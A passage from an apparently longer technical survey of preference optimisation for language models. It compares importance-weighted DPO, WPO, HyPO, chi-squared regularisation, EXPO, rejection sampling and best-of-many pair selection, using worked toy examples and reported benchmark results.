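Suppose developers want the average loss over pairs that the current model would write, but only have pairs from μ. If the two responses are independent draws, the current model produces a pair in which y beats y′ with probability proportional to π_θ(y) π_θ(y′) p(y ≻ y′). The dataset contains it with probability proportional to μ(y) μ(y′) p(y ≻ y′). The judge behaves the same way in both cases, so the last factor cancels when we divide one by the other. This leaves the pair's importance weight:

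v(y, y′) = π_θ(y) π_θ(y′) / ( μ(y) μ(y′) ).

Multiplying each recorded loss by v makes the average over the dataset an unbiased estimate of the average over the model's own pairs. This requires μ to give some probability to everything the model can write. Training also has to treat v as a constant when computing the gradient, or it could lower the loss by making difficult pairs improbable.

In the ideal case, the weights do not change DPO's solution, because a flexible model fits every pair at once. They matter when the model is limited or training stops early. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, with 5 X–Y, 5 Y–Z and 50 X–Z pairs, DPO made the best response, Y, less probable. At the start of training, exact weights would give each X–Z pair a tenth of the weight of each X–Y or Y–Z pair. The three kinds would then count equally, and DPO's first updates would make Y more probable.

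That correction works from the first step because μ differs from the starting model. If μ = π_ref, as in the example with A, B and C, every exact weight is 1 at the start, and C's pairs gain weight only as the model moves away from π_ref. The table shows the weights once the model has reached the target distribution at β = 0.5, where C has 64.6% of the probability.

| Pair | Expected number in 1,000 | Weight of each | Expected total weight |
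|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 178 | 0.35 | 62 |
| A and C | 1.8 | 140 | 252 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 1,035 | 205 |

On average, the comparisons with C now count for far more than those between A and B, as they should for a model that usually answers C. But a typical dataset has only about two pairs with C, so two labels would determine most of the gradient.

The *effective sample size* measures this cost. It estimates how many pairs drawn directly from the desired distribution would be as informative as the weighted ones. For n pairs whose weights average 1, it is n divided by the average squared weight. For a single response, the average squared weight here is

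Σ π*(y)²/π_ref(y) ≈ 418.

A pair's weight is the product of two such weights, so its average square is 418², or about 175,000. The effective sample size of 1,000 pairs is therefore about 0.006.

This figure somewhat understates the effective sample size for DPO. Nearly all of the 175,000 comes from pairs of C with itself, which appear once in a million draws and provide no training signal for DPO. If we count only pairs of different responses, the effective sample size is about 1.1, whereas 1,000 pairs drawn from the target would include about 519 such pairs. Either way, the weighted dataset contains almost no information about the target. At β = 1, where the target gives C a probability of only 4.5%, the first formula gives an effective sample size of 105.

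Long responses make the problem far worse, because the weights multiply over tokens. In the earlier example, two models each write 500 binary tokens, one choosing the first option with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6. The average squared weight is 1.04 per token, which compounds to about 330 million per response. For a pair of responses it is about 10^17, and no preference dataset is large enough to average out that much variance.

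Weights can only change the influence of responses already in the data. If response C is missing, the weighted loss compares only A and B, whatever the weighting formula. The alternative is to draw responses from an estimate of the target distribution before anyone labels them.

### Weighting by the current model's probability

Weighted preference optimisation (*WPO*; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), the best-known reweighting method, leaves out the denominator and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by π_θ(y_w) π_θ(y_l). Zhou and colleagues imagine drawing pairs from the current model and keeping only those that the dataset labels. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two probabilities.

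This argument applies to a dataset in which every pair appears once. But if the responses came from the starting model, common responses already make up most of the dataset, and WPO counts their frequency a second time. At the start of training, an A–B pair gets 99 times the weight of an A–C pair and is also 99 times as common, so the A–B pairs have 9,801 times the total weight. After the model has reached the target at β = 0.5, they still have about 24 times the total weight, whereas exact weights would favour the A–C pairs by four to one.

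Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the same objection in general form in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. WPO's weight is proportional to the exact weight only if the starting model gives every response the same probability. They accept that this assumption may be reasonable when nobody knows which model wrote the data, but developers usually do know.

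In practice, WPO departs from its derivation in a way that reduces the problem. The probability of a long response is tiny and varies enormously, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. They also divide each token's probability by the value expected for a token sampled from the model, so that the model's own responses all get a weight near 1. If A and C are each 500 tokens long and C is 900 times less probable than A, C's geometric mean is only 1.4% lower. WPO therefore barely lowers C's weight for being rare, and would barely raise it if C became hundreds of times more probable during training.

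The practical weight is therefore closer to a measure of how typical each token is of the model's own output. It reduces the influence of text in a style unlike the model's, which suits UltraFeedback because its responses come from a pool of other models. On that dataset, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7B Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five runs. Without the adjustment for expected token probability, the Mistral model reached 22.0%. The weights also improved results with other losses, raising IPO's win rate from 25.0% to 29.4%.

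The gains did not extend to every skill. Llama-3's accuracy on the maths test GSM8K was 74.7% after DPO and 72.0% after WPO. When the data combined the model's own responses with GPT-4's, it was 75.1% after DPO and 66.7% after WPO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO still performs worse than training on fresh responses.

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, WPO did better than DPO in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three, although they say it improved on DPO consistently despite the wrong weight. The only comparison with repeated runs favours WPO, by 47.0% to 43.7%.

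Zhou and colleagues also tested weighting each pair by the probability of just one of its responses. Using only the rejected response worked about as well as using both, while using only the preferred response did worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. The benefit therefore seems to come from giving more weight to mistakes that the model is likely to make.

That variant would also preserve the full influence of C's wins over A, because the weight of those pairs would depend only on A, which is common. However, it would distort the estimate, because a pair's weight would now depend on which response wins. With raw probabilities at the start of training, B's wins over A would count about nine times as much as A's wins over B. The estimated odds that B beats A would then be 25 to 1, when the true odds are 2.7 to 1.

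Like DPO, all these versions depend on the difference between two implicit rewards, so both responses in a pair can still become less probable. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes this dependence in WPO.

### Exact weights with a cap

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) applies the exact importance weight to DPO and IPO, with the starting model's probabilities in the denominator. The main aim is to better enforce the KL penalty, which offline losses enforce poorly once the model has moved away from the starting model.

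Near the starting model, either loss is approximately the sum of a constant, a term that rewards ranking the winner higher, and a term proportional to the average of h_θ², where h_θ is the difference between the two log-ratios. Lowering the last term pushes the model in the same direction as lowering KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) if the pairs come from the current model, but if they come from the starting model, this holds only near the starting model. In a small example with four responses, the gradients of the last term and the KL diverged as β fell, and eventually pointed in partly opposite directions. With exact weights, they stayed closely aligned.

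To control the variance, Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight at a maximum ε. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the weight and ε, but their description and results require the smaller.) Their best setting for summaries was log ε = 1, a cap of about 2.7. In the example with A, B and C, this cap would cut an A–C pair's weight from 140 to 2.7 and the expected total for such pairs from 252 to about 5, compared with 62 for the A–B pairs. The cap stabilises the method by removing nearly all the extra weight that C would have received.

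The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On Reddit summaries with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01), DPO and most of its regularised variants reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The importance-weighted version kept improving or levelled off, at a much lower KL divergence. On the other tests it did somewhat better than DPO:

| Method | Anthropic dialogue, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
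|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with exact weights and a cap | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |

Nguyen and colleagues obtained the results in the last two columns by training on UltraFeedback. Its responses do not come from their starting model, so the weights used for those results are not the exact ones.

They attribute the stability to weights that shrink during training. As probability moves away from the recorded responses, each pair counts for less, and training gradually stops. If half of the model's probability has moved to responses outside μ's range, the average pair weight is a quarter of its original value. This limits further damage but does not undo any, because no pair in the dataset trains the model to move that probability back. The weights also shrink whether the drift is harmful or good, so a model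 that has found an excellent unseen response stops learning in the same way.

### Reweighting the reward model's data

Importance weights can also correct two-stage RLHF. A reward model fitted to the starting model's responses becomes less accurate as training changes the responses it has to score. Ackermann and colleagues show that more data from the starting model does not solve this if the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. The training data then determine where it makes errors, so the best fit on the old responses is generally not the best fit on the new ones.

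Their method fits a reward model as usual, trains the language model against it with PPO, then fits a new reward model to the same labelled pairs, weighting each pair by v for the current model. They repeat this once or twice more. The language model generates fresh responses for PPO, but the judge never labels them. After each round, they also measure the KL penalty from the current model instead of the original one, arguing that the new reward model is accurate there.

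They prove that the weighted fit converges to the best available reward model for the current responses as data accumulate. The error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, W, and part of it falls only with the square root of the number of pairs. If W is ten times as large, keeping that part of the bound the same requires a hundred times as many pairs. For A, B and C at β = 0.5, W is more than 400,000 if we count pairs of C with itself and 1,035 if we do not.

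The language-model experiments also flatten the weights, even more strongly than a cap does, by raising each one to the power 0.001. An A–C pair's weight of 140 becomes 1.005. To halve a pair's weight, the pair would have to become about e^693 times less likely. Such ratios can occur over long responses, so the weights still reduce the influence of text that the model now has almost no chance of producing, but they do practically nothing for C.

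With three rounds, the method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. It also improved on PPO for larger summarisation models and for two chatbots. A breakdown of the gain, from single runs, suggests that the weights contributed only part of it:

| Method | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the newer model | 67.5% |
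| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the penalty accounts for about two thirds of the improvement of Ackermann and colleagues' method over PPO. Ordinary PPO with a weaker penalty did not perform as well as their method. The method still beat PPO when they reduced the number of labelled pairs, but DPO and WPO did better than both when there were few pairs.

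### Penalising drift on fresh responses

Reweighting approximates a KL penalty on the model's own responses. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), the method of Song and colleagues, measures that penalty directly. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs from the fixed dataset and compute the DPO loss.
2. Draw one new response to each prompt from the current model, without a label, and use log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) on these responses to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence.
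3. Update the model to lower the DPO loss plus λ times the KL divergence.

HyPO follows from the coverage theorem, in which a bounded reward keeps RLHF's solution within a fixed KL distance of the starting model. DPO would get the same guarantee if one discarded every solution outside that distance. Nobody can search through all models this way, so HyPO replaces the limit with a penalty, and the developer tunes its weight, λ.

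Song and colleagues tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, using GPT-4 as the judge and averaging over three runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO had higher win rates than DPO. It also stayed closer to the starting model, even after five passes through the data. PPO had higher win rates than HyPO, but HyPO needs neither a reward model nor PPO's value network. With only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained, HyPO scored 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09.

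The penalty works well on the unseen response U. Suppose U's probability has risen from one in a million to 9.5%. Nearly one in ten fresh responses is then U, each with a log-ratio of about 11.5, so the penalty strongly lowers U's probability. The same rise would hardly affect an offline loss.

But the new responses have no labels, so HyPO treats an excellent response the same way. With unlimited data and a flexible model, DPO alone would reach the target distribution. Adding the penalty moves the solution back towards the starting model and affects C most, because the penalty weights C by how often the current model writes it, while the DPO loss weights it by how often the starting model did. At β = 0.5, a λ of only 0.001 reduces C's share from 64.6% to about 3.5%, while B's odds against A hardly change.

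### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty, because it uses a logarithm, is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in its estimated rewards. They add a second penalty, the *chi-squared divergence*, which is half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over the starting model's responses.

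Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.96, and its chi-squared divergence is about 20. If C had been a thousand times less likely under the starting model, the KL divergence would be about 2.3 and the chi-squared divergence about 20,000.

The new penalty changes DPO very little on paper. Write z(y) = π_θ(y)/π_ref(y). With a KL penalty, the reward that makes a model optimal is β log z plus a constant. With both penalties, it is β(z + log z) plus a constant. Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) therefore replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss:

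L_χPO(θ) = −E_{(y_w, y_l)∼D}[ log σ( βφ(z(y_w)) − βφ(z(y_l)) ) ], where φ(z) = z + log z.

In exchange, χPO needs weaker coverage. Huang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a model π by the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over its own responses. Guarantees for DPO and PPO typically depend on the worst value over all candidate models, which is 1,000 in the example with A, B and C. The guarantee for χPO depends only on the value for the model it is compared with. χPO therefore performs at least nearly as well as any model that the data cover well, including the starting model.

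However, the guarantee is weak for a model that relies on C. The coverage value is about 3 for the target at β = 1 but 418 for the target at β = 0.5, which is also why the effective sample size was so small.

The solution itself shows how cautious the method is. With the true rewards and unlimited data, the two penalties lead to these distributions at β = 0.5:

| Response | Starting probability | KL penalty only | KL and chi-squared |
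|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 19.5% | 79.1% |
| B | 9.9% | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| C | 0.1% | 64.6% | 0.7% |

C becomes about seven times as common as before, rather than 646 times as common. β would have to fall to about 0.006 for C to make up half of the answers.

The same restraint prevents the failure in the earlier case, where a reward model mistakenly gave U a reward of 20. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the trained model wrote U 99.8% of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty would reduce this to about 0.002%. Because U and C are both rare responses with high estimated rewards, a penalty based on probabilities restrains both, even though only C's high reward is correct.

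The offline loss still does not directly constrain U's probability if no pair contains U. But raising that probability from one in a million to 90% would require an implicit reward of about 900,000β in χPO, compared with about 14β in DPO. A much looser limit on implicit rewards is therefore enough to rule out such a model in χPO.

A more common safeguard adds to DPO a fine-tuning term that keeps the recorded responses probable. Huang and colleagues prove that this does not give the same guarantee unless the set of available models satisfies a convexity condition, which language models do not satisfy. The summarisation results of Nguyen and colleagues agree with this, since at β = 0.01 DPO with a fine-tuning term still declined after its early peak, while χPO did not. On Anthropic's dialogues, though, χPO did worse than plain DPO, so the more robust method did not always produce the better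 model.

### Weakening the pull of the starting model

The methods described so far mostly restrain the model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that DPO sometimes restrains it too much. The paper focuses on pairs in which the starting model favours the rejected response. DPO's training signal weakens once training has reduced that preference enough, even if the model still favours the rejected response.

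C's comparisons with A are an extreme case. At β = 0.5, by the time the odds of C against A have risen from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 16, the factor in front of DPO's gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 on pairs that C wins. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO (which they also abbreviate to HyPO), ignores the starting model on such pairs. If Δ_θ and Δ_ref are the differences between the winner's and loser's log-probabilities under the trained and starting models, the loss becomes

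−log σ( β( Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref) ) ).

This can matter for many pairs, since about 45% of the UltraFeedback pairs had a negative Δ_ref even when the reference was a stronger, already aligned model. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across their chat benchmarks.

Unlike the penalties, Hybrid-DPO helps rare winners. Fitted to comparisons of A and C alone at β = 0.5, it would make C nearly 2,900 times as likely as A, where the usual target makes it 3.3 times as likely. But it also helps rare responses that are no better than the alternative. If a response is as rare as C and exactly as good as A, DPO leaves it 1/900 as likely as A, while Hybrid-DPO makes it 1/30 as likely, because Hybrid-DPO ignores the starting model when the rare response wins but not when it loses. A rare response that won a few comparisons by chance would benefit even more.

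*Explicit Preference Optimization* abandons the target distribution. The paper identifies two failures that DPO, IPO and many related losses share. First, if the starting model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, any of these losses that improves it on the second group must make it worse on the first, because the loss pushes the model away from its starting point on every prompt. Second, as β approaches zero, the solution collapses onto the single best response and loses all variety.

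Both failures occur however one defines the ideal model, as long as it does not give any response with certainty. For its own method, the paper chooses as the ideal a model whose probabilities match the preferences directly:

p(y ≻ y′) = π(y) / ( π(y) + π(y′) ).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means probabilities proportional to exp(r(y)). For A, B and C, the ideal probabilities are 1.7%, 4.7% and 93.6%, however rare C was to begin with. If a starting model already had these probabilities, DPO at β = 1 would raise C's to 99.7%.

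The paper proposes two losses, which it calls EXPO. The first adds two separate terms:

E_{(y_w, y_l)∼D}[ log( 1 + π_θ(y_l)/π_θ(y_w) ) ] − λ E_{y∼π_ref}[ log π_θ(y) ].

The first term fits the preferences without reference to the starting model, and the second keeps the starting model's responses probable. The other loss is a squared error that pulls the model's predicted win probability, π_θ(y_w)/(π_θ(y_w) + π_θ(y_l)), towards a weighted average of the recorded verdict and the starting model's own prediction. For both losses, the solution approaches the ideal as λ approaches zero, and approaches the starting model as λ approaches its upper limit.

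Small experiments confirmed the theory. With three responses whose ideal probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, EXPO recovered these probabilities at a very small λ, while DPO and IPO put almost all the probability on the first response. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model also had higher win rates when trained with either EXPO loss than when trained with DPO or IPO, on Anthropic's dialogues and on film reviews.

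This removes the discount that the usual target applies to rare responses, but language models need some of that discount because almost all possible responses are gibberish. If rewards are bounded and probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)), the gibberish collectively receives nearly all the probability. In DPO's target, the starting model keeps that probability low. EXPO relies on its second term for this, so λ cannot be too small.

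EXPO also still trains on pairs generated by the starting model. The toy experiment compared every pair of responses equally often, so it did not test what happens when the best response is rare. For A, B and C with one parameter each and λ near zero, the first gradient step raises B's parameter about 58 times as much as C's, compared with 43 times for DPO.

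## Choosing better responses to compare before training

If response C is missing from a dataset, no weight or penalty can add it. Developers can instead change the dataset once, before training. They sample many more responses, keep the most useful ones and then run DPO as usual. Most methods of this kind choose the responses with a reward model, so they need no new human labels.

### Rejection sampling

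Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, set out to train on pairs drawn from the target distribution instead of the starting model. Their method, RSO, has five steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the existing human comparisons.
2. Draw a response y from the starting model.
3. Keep it with probability exp((r̂(y) − r_max)/β), where r̂ is the estimated reward and r_max is the highest estimated reward of any response.
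4. Repeat until there are enough responses, pair them up, and let the reward model pick each winner.
5. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss or a similar one.

The chance of drawing y and then keeping it is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β). The kept responses therefore follow the target distribution for the estimated rewards, without the need to compute Z. With the correct rewards and β = 0.5, the example with A, B and C works out as follows.

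| Response | Chance of drawing it | Chance of keeping it | Share of kept responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.03% | 19.5% |
| B | 9.9% | 0.25% | 15.9% |
| C | 0.1% | 100% | 64.6% |

RSO keeps only about 0.15% of draws, so each kept response takes about 650 draws. C still turns up once in a thousand draws, as in ordinary sampling. RSO raises C's share of the kept responses by discarding nearly every A and B, which reduces the labels and training time needed, but not the draws.

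Fitting DPO to any labelled pairs is maximum likelihood, because the probability of a verdict on two given responses doesn't depend on where the responses came from. Their source does affect how precise the estimate is. Liu and colleagues' argument that DPO gives a proper maximum-likelihood estimate of the target policy only if the pairs come from that policy therefore goes too far.

For A, B and C, the difference in precision is large. Suppose the model has one parameter per response, the dataset is large, and every pair contains two different responses. By the standard large-sample approximation, training on pairs from the starting model would take about 84 times as many labels as training on pairs from the target to bring J equally close to its maximum. The best possible mix of pairs would take only about 18% fewer labels than pairs from the target. So the recommendation is good here,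 although the argument for it is not quite right.

In practice, Liu and colleagues drew a fixed 64 responses per prompt instead of drawing until enough survived. They used the highest reward in the batch as r_max and kept eight responses. A batch of 64 contains C only about 6% of the time. Without C, the kept responses are about 55% A and 45% B, which is the right ratio between those two, but the response that should be most common is missing. If C appears once, among 63 different wordings of A and B, it fills one of the eight places, far below its target share of 65%. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and from only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. If A, B and C were single tokens, the temperature alone would cut C's probability from 0.1% to about 0.006%.

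Liu and colleagues compared three sources of preference pairs under the DPO loss, using a 770-million-parameter model and an 11-billion-parameter reward model. PaLM 2, a large Google model, judged each trained model's output against a reference text, and human raters chose the best of the three models' outputs.

| Source of pairs | Reddit summaries: win rate | Reddit summaries: raters' choice | Anthropic dialogue: win rate | Anthropic dialogue: raters' choice |
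|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human comparisons | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| Starting model, labelled by the reward model | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

On dialogue, nearly all of the gain in win rate came from replacing other models' responses with the starting model's own, and rejection sampling added only 1.4 points. On summaries, rejection sampling accounted for most of the gain, and the raters clearly preferred its output.

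A further test on the summaries separated the effect of selecting responses from the effect of training on more of them. The win rate was 68.5% when training on eight random responses, 68.8% on all 64, and 71.9% on the eight that RSO selected. The extra sampling and scoring took less than 10% of the total training time.

Liu and colleagues selected responses with β = 0.5 but used β = 0.05 in the loss, so the pairs came from a distribution much closer to the starting model than the loss's target distribution. Their method therefore follows the theory less closely than it appears to.

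Developers still use variants of the idea. To teach a model when to reason at length, *Ada-RS* (2026) applies rejection sampling to whole pairs of responses. It draws equal numbers of responses with and without a thinking phase and accepts pairs according to their rewards.

### Resampling from a fixed batch

Rejection sampling can take any number of draws to produce one response. *ARM* (Pang, Xiong and Zhou, 2024) targets the same distribution with a fixed number of draws. It draws n responses from the starting model and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)/β). This is called self-normalised importance sampling because each weight is divided by the sum of the weights in the batch instead of the unknown Z.

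The result approaches the target only as n grows. With 32 draws at β = 0.5, C would make up about 3% of the selected responses instead of 65%, because most batches do not contain it. Even with 1,000 draws, it would make up only about 45%.

ARM also replaces the winner labels with the reward model's estimated win probabilities, which would be 73% for B against A if the rewards were right. This gives the DPO loss a finite minimum.

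With GPT-4 as the judge, ARM beat the human-preferred responses 71.0% of the time on Reddit summaries and 77.7% on Anthropic's dialogues, compared with 65.8% and 67.3% for DPO on the original comparisons. With only 8,000 human-labelled comparisons, ARM reached 64.2% on summaries, compared with 52.6% for DPO. ARM's training data differed from DPO's in both the responses and the labels, so we cannot tell from these results how much the resampling contributed.

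On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, increasing the number of draws, n, from 16 to 32 raised the win rate from 47.8% to 50.1%, but increasing it to 64 or 128 gave no clear further gain. The best responses to these instructions might not have been very rare, or the reward model might not have scored them above the others.

### Pairing the best of many draws

A simpler and more common approach, as in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, is to draw several responses, score them all, and pair the best with the worst. The chance of drawing C at least once is about 0.4% with four draws, 6% with 64, 18% with 200 and 63% with 1,000. More draws should therefore give better data, if the reward model scores C accurately.

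Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that drawing more responses and training on the best and worst often fails to improve the model. They drew up to 400 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The training loss reached lower values as the number of responses grew.

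To find the cause, they treated the rewards for each prompt as roughly normally distributed and picked seven responses: the best, the worst, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. They built a dataset for each of the 21 possible pairings and trained each of four models on every dataset. They then repeated some of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 draws.

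| Preferred response | Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 42.0% |
| Best | 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| Best | 1 standard deviation below | 48.3% |
| Best | Mean | 48.2% |
| Best | 2 standard deviations above | 28.4% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2 standard deviations below | 50.7% |
| 2 standard deviations above | Worst | 39.4% |

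Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing a rejected response whose reward is two standard deviations below the mean. The table supports avoiding the very worst response more clearly than it supports that exact choice, since a rejected response at the mean did almost as well. Pairs with similar rewards did badly, which fits Geng and colleagues' finding that the model learns little from very small quality gaps.

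Pan and colleagues found that the choice of rejected response mattered little, but they picked their worst response from only five. The worst of 400 is far more extreme. For a normal distribution, the gap between best and worst grows from about 2.3 standard deviations with five draws to about 5.5 with 200.

Xiao and colleagues explain this by saturation. When the two rewards are very far apart, log σ of their difference is nearly flat, so the pair provides little gradient. But this explanation uses the reward model's scores in place of the implicit rewards in the DPO loss. The implicit rewards all start at zero, however far apart the scores are, so saturation can only set in once the model has learned to separate the two responses. That may happen quickly if the worst response is obviously defective, in which case the model learns to avoid a defect that it rarely produces anyway.

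Their final recipe selects the preferred response from all n draws and uses the lowest-scoring of only five draws as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, although for a normal distribution it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below. Performance generally rose as n increased from five to 200, but dropped slightly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. In the example of A, B and C, this recipe would pair C with A or B whenever C was drawn, providing the comparison that the original data lacked.

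Some selection rules favour rare responses directly. Song's (2026) survey of alignment data, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, mentions DivPO, which filters for responses that are both good and unusual. Such a rule would help select C from among many good but common answers, but only if C appears in the sample.

### Responses from stronger models and human edits

The value of drawing more samples depends on how rare good responses are. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes checking whether the model produces the desired behaviour at all when sampled many more times. If it does, selection and training can make that behaviour more common. Otherwise, the response has to come from another source, usually a stronger model or a human editor.

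The drawback, as Song's survey notes, is that the model then trains on text it is unlikely to write. In the target distribution at β = 0.5, C's reward advantage of 4 multiplies its odds against A by about 2,981. That is enough to make C more likely than A if C starts at one in a thousand. But a 200-token expert answer might start at 10^−50, and with the same reward its target probability would still be below 10^−46. A model that fitted the comparison perfectly would almost never write that answer. Training on it helps only if it also raises the probability of similar answers that the model can write, such as ones that use the same method in the model's own words.

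Outside responses can still be the better choice for a weak model, as Sun and colleagues found with Zephyr.

Editing the model's own answer is a compromise, because most of the text is still what the model generated. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), about a Polish model, describes preference data that included manually corrected responses. It also warns that DPO can make the preferred response less probable, especially when the two responses differ little, as an answer and its corrected version often do. The developers therefore used DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the preferred response is less probable than under the starting model. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, edit distance predicted this fall poorly, but the responses in a lightly edited pair probably have similar hidden embeddings too.

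### Selecting pairs by the starting model's probabilities

Developers can also improve a dataset by removing pairs. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, do this without a reward model. They keep a pair only if

| log π_ref(y_w)/|y_w| − log π_ref(y_l)/|y_l| | ≥ δ,

where |y| is the number of tokens in response y. The outer bars denote an absolute value, so it does not matter which response the starting model finds more probable. In UltraFeedback, pairs with a larger gap also tended to have a larger difference in GPT-4's quality scores.

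Training on the selected pairs gave higher MT-Bench scores (out of 10) than training on the full dataset. Mistral 7B rose from 6.96 to 7.13 with 70% of the pairs, Llama-3 8B from 7.40 to 7.80 with 31%, and Llama-3.1 8B from 7.74 to 7.88 with 57%. The gains were largest on coding, maths and reasoning. Diwan and colleagues did not compare the selected pairs with random subsets of the same size. Fewer pairs mean fewer updates, and DPO often reaches its best win rate early in training, so using less data might have helped regardless of which pairs were selected.

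The rule does little for rare responses like C. If A and C are each 500 tokens long and C is 900 times less probable than A, the gap is only 0.014 per token, far below the thresholds of 0.5 to 2. Pairs above those thresholds usually contain text in a style very unlike the model's. WPO gives such text less weight, yet it also improved results on UltraFeedback. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and Diwan and colleagues leave open why large gaps should help.

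### When the reward model misjudges rare responses

RSO, ARM and best-of-many selection all depend on a reward model's score for responses like C. If developers trained the reward model on comparisons between the starting model's responses, its training data included few responses like C. If it then scores C no higher than B, C would make up only 0.45% of the responses RSO selects, even if the developers had drawn millions.

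The opposite error can do more damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* warns that training against a faulty reward moves probability towards responses that score well without being acceptable. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the least acceptable of three responses has a starting probability of 2%, but the reward model mistakenly scores it slightly higher than the other two. With four draws, it would be the preferred response in about 8% of best-against-worst pairs. With 64 draws, that share would rise to about 73%, so most pairs would favour the least acceptable response.

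RSO is much safer here. At β = 0.5, the bad response would make up only 2.4% of the selected responses, because its lead in score is tiny. Liu and colleagues note that taking only the top responses, which is the limit of RSO as β approaches zero, relies entirely on the reward model. They tried four values of β for selection, from 0 to 5, and 0.5 worked best.

Their results still show signs of the problem. On Anthropic's dialogues, RSO's win rate was 86.9% when judged by the reward model used for selection, 59.2% when judged by a separately trained reward model, and 41.0% when judged by PaLM 2. Part of this difference comes from using different judges, but the gap between the two reward models was 28 points for RSO, compared with 16 for DPO on the original data.

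*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model of training against a faulty reward to show that errors about the best responses matter most. Suppose the reward model ranks responses correctly except that it reverses the order of the top tenth. As the KL penalty weakens, the trained model concentrates on the response with the highest score, which is actually the worst of that top tenth. The trained model's win rate against the starting model therefore approaches 90% instead of 100%. Reversing the order of the bottom tenth instead would make almost no difference.

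Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 5,000 responses from the model being trained became no better at guiding training when they added 5,000 excellent responses from stronger models to its data. They note that other groups have succeeded with far more data, up to 20 million samples.

Their alternative is a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A language model compares two excellent responses and adds what distinguishes them to the rubric, and another language model then scores responses against the list. The stronger models' text shapes the criteria, but the trained model doesn't have to imitate it. Refining the rubric with four such comparisons raised its agreement with the judge from 40.3% to 49.2% on pairs of good responses, counting ties as errors, but only from 66.2% to 68.9% on pairs of weaker responses.

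Reinforcement learning with the most refined rubrics gave a win rate of 34.4% on health questions, compared with 21.7% with the unrefined rubrics. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which favours the method. But scores on a separate health benchmark also improved. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether rubric scores would also produce better preference pairs for offline training.

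Developers who can afford some new human labels can avoid the reward model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate a large pool of responses cheaply and ask judges to compare only the most informative pairs. They prove that DPO's shortfall in J is at most proportional to

tr( I · Σ⁺ ) / n,

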